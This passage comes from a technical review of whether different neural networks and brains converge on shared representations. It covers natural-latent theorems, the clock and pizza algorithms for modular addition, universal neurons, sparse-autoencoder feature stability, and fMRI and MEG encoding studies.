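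Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it also satisfies redundancy, so by the theorem it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever that is. This guarantee requires redundancy. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially accounts for whatever the two share, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

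Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority satisfies redundancy approximately, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority. They disagree mainly when the coin is close to fair. Either batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so about 6 per cent of coins are too close to fair for a batch to show reliably which side they favour. For these coins, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. That suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits across all coins, and an exact calculation gives 0.058.

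In general, if mediation holds to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known. For Carol's coin the limit is $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Anyone who knows the bias can therefore say which side won the first batch with very little doubt, however they came to represent the bias.

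The example also shows how hard it is for one variable to meet both conditions. The exact bias satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because no finite batch determines it exactly. The majority nearly satisfies redundancy, but by a rough calculation it accounts for only about 0.9 of the 3.9 bits of information that the batches share. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is one compromise, and finer rounding improves mediation but weakens redundancy.

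According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), most probability distributions have no single variable that captures exactly what two parts share. A variable that explains all of the dependence between the parts generally has to contain more information than can be recovered with certainty from either one. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that one per cent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Useful results therefore depend on approximate natural latents, with errors small enough for the limit to be informative.

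### From the theorem to neural networks

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts and make exactly the same predictions about those parts. Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly identical predictions are not always enough. In their example, a channel carries a million bits. The first agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the second is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the whole message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent, while an empty variable is very nearly one for the second.

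Nielsen and colleagues found a similar problem in classifiers, where a small KL divergence allowed very different representations. The channel example is extreme, however, because its two agents hold opposite views about how the channel works, and two language models trained on overlapping text probably do not differ in that way. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents for which close predictions do guarantee some similarity, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows, and they describe it as mediocre.

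Also, the theorem guarantees only that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's, and that function might be extremely complicated. If Bob's latent is a complete recording of $X_1$, it contains Alice's concept, but finding the concept could be as hard as learning it from scratch. A probe is linear, so it can recover Alice's latent only if the function is roughly linear, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. *Natural Latents* cautions in its discussion that anyone who applies its results directly to language models is probably confused about both the results and the models.

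The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires that the world be full of variables that nearly satisfy both conditions, and that real learners use them. These are empirical claims that no theorem proves. Wentworth believes the first because science works. If everything about a distant system mattered, nobody could do a controlled experiment. A concept such as "dog" can also nearly satisfy the conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* proposes dividing dogs at random into groups of a thousand or more. Each group is large enough to estimate the general properties of dogs, and once those are known, one group reveals little more about another.

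Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect different learners to form the same concepts. The first is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before they heard it. This is good evidence that people form similar concepts, but children also have similar brains, so it doesn't show that a very different learner would do the same. The second reason is that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two parts share, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it. They present this as an intuitive expectation, not a result.

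In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood objects that systems converge on a concept almost entirely because they are similar to one another. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. To show that goals matter too, he describes a game played on a board of black and white squares that starts in a random pattern. One agent scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If their programs have to be short, the first agent will use the concept of a top half and the second will use the concept of a rim. Harwood concludes that the hypothesis is defensible only if it is limited to systems with similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, and that it then risks being trivial.

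Wentworth replied that only the surroundings have to be similar. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they were capable enough to need them. He accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if agents with fairly general capabilities but different goals or constraints did not converge. Less capable agents may each use only some of the natural abstractions, but these should still come from a discrete set rather than a continuum.

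The reply makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but most tests on today's narrow systems would not count against it. The hypothesis will also be circular if "general" comes to mean "has the natural abstractions". Harwood's game is not quite a fair test either, because the squares of a random board share nothing that a natural latent could capture, but it does show that an agent can need concepts that are not natural latents. This problem affects predictors less than agents with their own goals, because predictors all have much the same objective. For the same reason, agreement among predictors is weak evidence about learners with other objectives.

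### Convergence without a claim about the world

The convergent abstraction hypothesis is that learners form similar concepts when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. It is modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all evolved much the same streamlined shape because they had to move fast through water. But they also all inherited backbones, which evolved only once. Squid, which swim fast without a backbone, look quite different. Convergence on the streamlined shape was therefore contingent on being a vertebrate.

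The need to compress is probably the strongest pressure toward shared concepts. An apple contains about $10^{25}$ atoms, but its position, its velocity and a few other numbers are enough for most predictions about it. Almost any learner with limited memory should therefore represent objects. Other concepts arise under narrower conditions. Intelligent aliens would probably have concepts of arithmetic and geometry, and those of roughly human size would probably distinguish solids from liquids and containers from their contents. Only aliens who studied human life would be likely to have concepts of money or promises.

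The hypothesis allows for natural latents, but treats them as one cause of convergence among several. The natural abstraction hypothesis is stronger, since it implies that any accurate predictor would form a given concept regardless of who produced its data. Evidence that similar networks agree supports both hypotheses, so it is not a reason to favour the stronger one. The difference matters in practice because systems that share a concept due to similar pressures may stop sharing it when those pressures change. For instance, image classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs but disagree on slightly altered ones, and how much they disagree depends on how they process images at different resolutions. Whether a network's concept of goodness is equally fragile is a question about both values and prediction.

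A defender of natural abstractions can answer that the natural abstractions and convergent hypotheses differ less than claimed. Wings evolved several times because the laws of aerodynamics allow flight, so a convergent trait is evidence about the world and the kind of animal taken together. The convergent hypothesis does not define "similar", so if two networks fail to converge, one can always say that their pressures were not similar enough. To make the hypothesis informative, its proponents have to specify in advance which differences will matter for which concepts, as biologists can when they predict that a swimmer without a backbone will not look like a shark.

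### Human measurements at human scales

All these arguments face the objection that networks learn from data people have produced and selected, rather than from the world itself. People wrote the text, chose what to photograph, and built cameras for the narrow band of light that humans can see. Most of the data concern objects between roughly a millimetre and a few kilometres across, over times from seconds to years. If a text model and an image model both represent cars, the reason may be that people photograph and write about cars. Adding satellite pictures, medical scans and protein structures widens the selection, but people also designed the instruments that produced these data and decided what to measure. On this view, networks converge on a human-scale picture of the world, and networks trained on, say, quantum simulations or the distribution of galaxies might converge on something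 else.

The objection extends to physics. Physicists use different concepts at different scales, and the theories do not always join smoothly. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays bunch together, and describing what is really there requires concepts from wave optics. More data from more scales might therefore lead to a patchwork of representations instead of a single one. Even temperature seems to involve choices. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, a physicist has to divide its possible states into cells, and nothing in classical physics fixes their size. A gas of molecules and a gas of light can also have the same temperature even though they have nothing microscopic in common.

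The points about temperature are the weaker part of this case. Changing the size of the cells adds a constant to the entropy but does not change the temperature. A natural latent requires only that the parts of one system agree, not that every system has the same microscopic basis. Wentworth and Lorell also answer the point about the patchwork. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and a new theory accounts for everything that connects them, the old theory's natural latents must be functions of the new theory's variables. This applies where the old theory worked, but not to the bright lines where ray optics fails.

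The part about data is harder to answer, because the theorem takes the choice of observables as given. Defenders of natural abstractions can say that if the world contains natural latents, people will have found many of them useful and named them, so a network could acquire a natural concept by reading about it. That is plausible for "water" and "dog", but less so for "polite", which depends on what people happen to care about. So a shared corpus and a shared world can both be part of the explanation, and their roles may differ from one concept to the next.

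### Telling world, corpus and learning bias apart

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* finds no consensus on what representations are converging to. But the proposed explanations for convergence make different predictions about the effects of changing the data, the learner or the test.

Researchers could train a network only on data that people did not select for their interest, such as continuous recordings from weather satellites or seismometers. If the network came to represent storms, and a simple map converted its representation into a text model's, human writing could hardly explain the agreement. A critic could reply that people still designed the satellite, but if every possible measurement counts as human, no experiment could provide evidence against the objection. A more specific version of the objection would predict that agreement weakens steadily as the instruments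 and scales become less like those of the human senses, which researchers could check. Edamadaka and colleagues' work on models of molecules is a step toward such a test, although the models' training sets overlapped and people chose the molecules.

Cases in which human usage departs from other evidence would also help show whether shared concepts come from the corpus or from the world. Seventeenth-century English writers commonly called whales fish. A model trained on their books would presumably place whales near cod, while a model trained on measurements of skeletons would place them nearer to cattle. If most concepts varied with the training data in this way, the corpus would be the better explanation. If networks trained on text still tended to recover the anatomical grouping, perhaps from remarks that whales breathe air and produce milk, that would be evidence that the concepts come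 from the world.

To test for learning bias, one has to keep the data the same and change the learner. Swapping one architecture for another is a limited test, because they all learn by gradient descent, and the skull networks suggest that a different search process can lead to a very different solution. Another method is to keep the networks and scramble the data. If networks agree as much after training on scrambled images as on real ones, or as much before any training, their agreement cannot come from what they learned about the world. A representation also depends on both the network and its inputs, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out, so two networks may look alike partly because the test images fall into obvious groups. Corpus and learning bias can also both have detectable effects on the same models, as they did in Edamadaka and colleagues' models of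 materials.

Simulated worlds would allow the most direct comparison between the natural abstraction hypothesis and the convergent hypothesis, because the researcher decides which variables generate the data. The researcher could make some variables recoverable from many separate parts of the simulation and others from only one, while keeping them equally useful for prediction, and then train learners with different architectures, sensors and objectives on the data. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the learners should increasingly settle on the variables recoverable from many parts as they become more capable, however much they differ. If only the convergent hypothesis is right, their agreement should continue to depend on how similar they are.

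## Which features and circuits recur across training runs

Two networks may sort inputs into the same categories but compute their answers differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, therefore compare those parts directly. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that many different networks form the same features and circuits, a claim they called universality. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which the network uses to compute some features from others.

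The universality claim has stronger and weaker versions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) separates four possible claims: that networks produce the same outputs, follow the same steps to produce them, represent the same information, or contain matching individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses "weak universality" to mean that networks implement the same algorithms through different internal representations. If only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

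### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, has become a standard test case because researchers can check a network on every possible input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to take two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 58 and output the remainder of $a+b$ on division by 59. (A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, alternates ordinary layers of neurons with attention, an operation that combines information from different positions in the input.) In many of the trained networks, the vectors for the 59 numbers lay on circles:

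$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}.$$

The frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. A network typically has several circles with different frequencies.

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found an algorithm that adds the two angles, much as one works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Zhong and colleagues call it the clock. It requires products such as $\cos wa\cos wb$, which attention can supply. The clock gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

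$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. By the rules for adding sines and cosines, their midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}2\Big).$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the lines for different sums divide the disc like a pizza. The midpoint's direction has half the required angle. The network doubles it using absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score is then approximately

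$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though their sums, 8 and 10, differ. Additional circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one of its circles, it got 33 per cent of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right.

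Zhong and colleagues kept the task and training data fixed and varied the starting weights, the number and width of the layers, and the strength of attention, from constant to fully learned. Weak attention usually led to the pizza algorithm and strong attention to the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary that shifted as the networks became wider. Every one-layer network in the comparison was perfectly accurate, so test results could not have revealed the difference. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks had circular vectors, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper networks.

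### One algorithm or several

On this evidence, the algorithm is contingent on the architecture even for a very simple task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all carry out one more abstract algorithm. In each architecture, they found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

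$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi fa}n+\phi_L\Big)+\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi fb}n+\phi_R\Big),$$

where $n$ is the modulus, $f$ a frequency, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants called phases. Such neurons pick out groups of possible answers that lie close together on the circle of frequency $f$. One group leaves many candidates, but groups from several circles overlap only around the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones grows no faster than in proportion to $\log n$, and the number in trained networks grew at about that rate. But networks with one hidden layer and fixed input vectors learned about $n/2$ frequencies.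 Networks with a learned input layer or a second hidden layer learned only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

A sufficiently abstract description will fit almost any two solutions. McCracken and colleagues' analogy is a search procedure that remains the same algorithm whether it uses a linked list or a queue. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved a more precise claim about the shape that the first-layer activations form. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the activations for all pairs of numbers form the pizza's disc, and if the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. A linear map flattens this torus into the disc. Neurons of this form cannot produce the clock's circle in the first layer.

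A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published contained the same disc as a pizza network, with two directions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases had nearly the same distribution with and without learned attention. Networks that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of combined, formed a torus.

This is good evidence that clock and pizza networks begin the calculation in the same way, but weaker evidence about how they finish it, because Zhong and colleagues distinguished them mainly by their outputs. The right answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$ in their pizza example and much less in their clock example. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied that measure to networks trained on sums modulo 31 and found almost no dependence on $a-b$ in any of them. This result is consistent with both a clock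 and a torus, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

In the same study, networks with the same learning rule and data but different starting weights had output scores that correlated at only 0.45, presumably in part because they settled on different frequencies. Changing the learning rule hardly altered this correlation. The solution can also recur within a larger task. In a network trained on compositional arithmetic, *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that matches the theoretical form for modular addition almost perfectly.

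Researchers can also disagree about networks that were trained alike. McCracken and colleagues describe one group that studied networks trained on modular addition and on combining permutations, and concluded that both used the same general algorithm. Another group analysed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### Neurons and attention heads in language models

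Nobody can check a language model on every input, so researchers look for parts that respond alike on a large sample of text. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that shared an architecture and a corpus and differed in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. Since a search over so many neurons will find some high correlations anyway, they subtracted the best correlation that remained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model. A neuron's excess correlation is

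$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture.

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if this excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. One was active just after a comma, another in medical text, and others in response to a particular letter. The versions of each model differed only in seed, so models that also differ in data or architecture should have even fewer matching neurons.

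Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement at three points in the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent, and over 80 per cent of those that were universal at one point remained so at the next. The final share would be 11 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.4 per cent with 0.6, so such figures are hard to interpret without the threshold. They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had minimal effect. It is plausible that universal neurons matter more, but a difference this large is hard to believe, since the others make up about 94 per cent of the total.

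The models may have learned the same features despite their low share of universal neurons, because a feature need not line up with any one neuron. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that different seeds lead to the same features up to a rotation, based on evidence from a two-layer transformer and the small model Pythia-70m.

Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, also have some properties that recur across training runs and others that vary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares heads that attend mainly to the previous token in Pythia models of different sizes and random seeds. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably from seed to seed. The small models in *Embryology of a Language Model* also shared a broad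 layout, though some details of how it formed differed.

A circuit diagram that names particular attention heads may describe only one training run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Unless a circuit in that model also appears in models trained with other random seeds, researchers should not treat it as an account of the disease.

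### Two dictionaries for one model

Since single neurons are a poor guide to features, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network, trained on the activations of the model under study. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $e_i$ are directions from a learned dictionary of perhaps tens of thousands, and only a few of the coefficients $z_i$ differ from zero. Each direction counts as one feature. The common TopK variety keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features in this way and so to check, for instance, that it would never lie. That hope presupposes that there is one correct list.

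In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another, $e_i$, that writes it. For each kind of direction, they paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42 per cent of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

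Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, so making them bigger seems unlikely to produce a complete list of features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. The researchers compared only the writing directions, so these figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Removing the unstable features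 damaged the reconstruction of the activations far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation than to broader meanings.

The main finding is that unstable features are reproducible as a group. The individual directions differ between dictionaries, but the unstable features of each dictionary span much the same subspace of the activations, just as two people can choose different pairs of axes for a plane and still describe the same plane. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the full number of dimensions, so even a random subspace of that size would capture a good part of any set of vectors. But chance would not explain why the subspace from one seed fitted the unstable features of other seeds about as well as it fitted its own.

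Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that this mechanism can produce instability in artificial data built from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the learned features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some unstable features in real models may arise differently.

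### What makes a feature stable

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of computation, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would recur. In Pythia-70m, the best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. For a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable feature, this measure ranks the stable one higher about 82 per cent of the time. The figure is 61 per cent for how often a feature is active and 87 per cent for six measures combined.

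Features in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region would seem to leave more freedom to choose different directions, as the comparison with a plane also suggests. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. So the crowded features probably did not seem stable merely because they were matched to close neighbours of their true counterparts. The freedom to choose different axes may explain some instability, but crowding does not seem to be a sign of that freedom.

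The autoencoder's settings also strongly affect how many features are stable. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 64 per cent of features were stable with $k=64$ and only 3 per cent with $k=256$, although most features in the $k=256$ dictionary were hardly ever active. Gerasimov and colleagues tested an older design that penalises large coefficients instead of keeping a fixed number of them. Under 1 per cent of its features were unstable, but its reconstruction was less accurate.

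More training data makes a dictionary's features more reproducible, but accurate reconstruction requires much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full dictionary, but only 2 per cent of features matched by a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

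### Separating the model from the tool

Each of these dictionary comparisons examined a single model, so the disagreements depend on how researchers inspected it. They are not evidence that a second training run would have learned different features. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons without using a learned dictionary, so the differences they found are in the models, though perhaps only in how each model's features line up with its neurons.

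Dictionaries from two different models can differ because of the models, the autoencoders used to build the dictionaries, or both. Suppose the two dictionaries share 30 per cent of their features. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 42 per cent, much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. A fair comparison therefore needs several dictionaries for each model.

The autoencoders' own starting weights also matter. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a published collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind the collection that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed, so some of the matches may reflect their shared starting weights.

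*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoided having to match separate dictionaries by fitting one dictionary to four base models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own maps into and out of the dictionary, but each feature has the same index in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations, while a separate dictionary for each model explained 83.1 per cent. When features were selected independently for each model, the correlation between models in feature strength was 1.8 times as high for shared features as for features matched after separate training.

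Part of this agreement comes from the method. The training loss is lower when one model's coefficients can reconstruct another model's activations, so training favours features the models share. The experiment shows that one dictionary can describe four models with little loss, but not that its features are the natural parts of any of them. A different seed might yield another shared dictionary that fits equally well.

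Although the features depend on the seed, they are not just artifacts of the autoencoder. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so the stability in the trained GPT-2 must largely come from what the model learned. Automatically generated descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so a convincing label is no evidence that a feature will recur.

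## Agreement between artificial networks and brains, and where it breaks down

Every network compared so far learned by gradient descent, so some of what they share may come from the training method. Human brains learn differently and take in far less text. If brains and networks still represent pictures and sentences in similar ways, a common training method cannot be the whole explanation. However, some of the similarity could still arise because the networks' training data came from humans.

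### Recordings, linear fits and controls

In a typical study, volunteers look at photographs or listen to a story while a scanner records their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. It gives the timing of activity far more precisely than fMRI, but the location less precisely. Researchers then run the same photographs or story through a network and compare its activations with the recordings.

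They can compare the distances between stimuli, using RSA, but it is more common to predict the recordings from the activations. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models, and 22 of them took this approach. Let the rows of $X$ be the network's activations for each stimulus, and the rows of $Y$ the brain's responses. Ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

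$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Researchers fit $W$ on some of the stimuli and use it to predict the responses to the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the encoding score.

An encoding score is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the recordings are. Recordings differ even when the same person sees the same photograph twice, so even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score the data allow. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by predicting one person's responses from everyone else's and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. The paper then divides the raw score by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.4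 becomes 0.5.

A second control repeats the fit with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, so its score cannot come from learning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models reached about half the score of trained ones. A random network still combines its input in many ways, and some of these combinations happen to correlate with things that affect the brain, such as how much of a passage a person has already heard.

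Scores also depend on how researchers divide the stimuli. If sentences from one passage appear in both the fitting and the test data, the regression can exploit what they have in common. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out entire topics, the raw scores of their trained models halved, and those of the untrained models fell even more. They also checked the measures by feeding the trained models random tokens while keeping the brain recordings the same. The encoding score fell, as it should, but CKA stayed about as high as with the real sentences.

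### Size, training and data in vision networks

Published networks usually differ in size, data and objective at once, so comparing them with brains doesn't show which factor makes a network brain-like. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied these factors separately by training eight versions of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four, all looking at photographs.

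Training made the most difference. In the largest network, with 7 billion weights, the encoding score averaged over voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, and reached half its final value within about 2 per cent of the training run. The best voxel reached 0.45. The network's order of processing also came to match the brain's, with early layers best predicting the brain's earliest responses to a picture and deep layers its later ones. At the start of training, this relation was reversed.

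Size made less difference. The score rose only from 0.096 for the smallest network in the size comparison, which had 21 million weights, to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The increase was statistically clear and was largest in higher brain regions, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex. The network with 7 billion weights scored 0.09, lower than the smallest network, so Raugel and colleagues may have computed its score differently from those in the size comparison.

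To test the effect of data, researchers trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite pictures and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, which suggests that some of the resemblance does not depend on people's choices of what to photograph. But the network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in the first visual area of the cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

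Raugel and colleagues suggest that this network did better because ordinary photographs resemble what human brains have learned to process. Another possible reason is that the volunteers were also looking at ordinary photographs, which the other two networks had not been trained on. Recordings of people looking at satellite pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

### Stimuli on which models agree

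If networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations, the resemblance should be strongest where networks also resemble one another. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) tested this using sets of sentences and images that various high-performing models represented alike, and sets that the models represented differently. In both language and vision, the models predicted brain responses better for the sets they represented alike.

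Hosseini, Casto and colleagues conclude that models align with brains because both converge on the same representations. The result fits that explanation, but the two sets of stimuli may differ in other ways. For instance, networks and people could agree on pictures with one obvious subject without agreeing on pictures in general. The conclusion also requires that brain responses to both sets are equally reliable, since noisier responses are harder for any model to predict.

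Agreement seems to depend partly on the stimulus. In their later work on images and captions, Hosseini and colleagues measured how much three vision models disagreed about each image, and used this to predict how far a fourth model would depart from the consensus of those three. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, depending on which model they held out.

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures and objectives, and scored each by how well it recurred in other networks. The dimensions that recurred most also matched the brain best. One would expect this if a network's idiosyncratic dimensions come from its own training run and its shared dimensions come from the structure of natural images.

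### Larger language models and longer vectors

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that larger and better language models should be closer to the brain. Several of the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed found this, and one reported that encoding scores rise with the logarithm of model size. But larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors.

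Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested whether the longer vectors explain the trend. They first compared 25 trained models from five families, with vectors of 768 to 9,216 numbers, against two fMRI datasets and three datasets of reading times. Larger models predicted the human data better on three of the five datasets. They then compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia models, and found that the untrained models' predictions also improved with size on four of the datasets.

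The important measure is therefore how much a trained model adds to an untrained one of the same size. Lin and colleagues found that this contribution shrank as models grew and reached zero at a few billion weights on most of the datasets. They infer that larger language models may process sentences in a less human-like way. A more cautious reading is that when a regression has thousands of predictors and limited data, even random vectors can capture most of what it can find, which leaves little for training to add.

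AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided the problem by taking 128 units from every model. They studied eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points during training. With the number of units fixed, model size did not reliably predict similarity to the brain. Similarity peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, out of about 300 billion, and then levelled off or declined.

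The models' similarity to the brain rose more closely in line with their command of grammar than with their knowledge of the world or their ability to reason, both of which kept improving after the similarity had stopped rising. This may be because AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models with the language network, a set of brain regions that respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic. A model could match these regions perfectly and still differ from people in whatever depends on other parts of the brain, including much of moral judgement.

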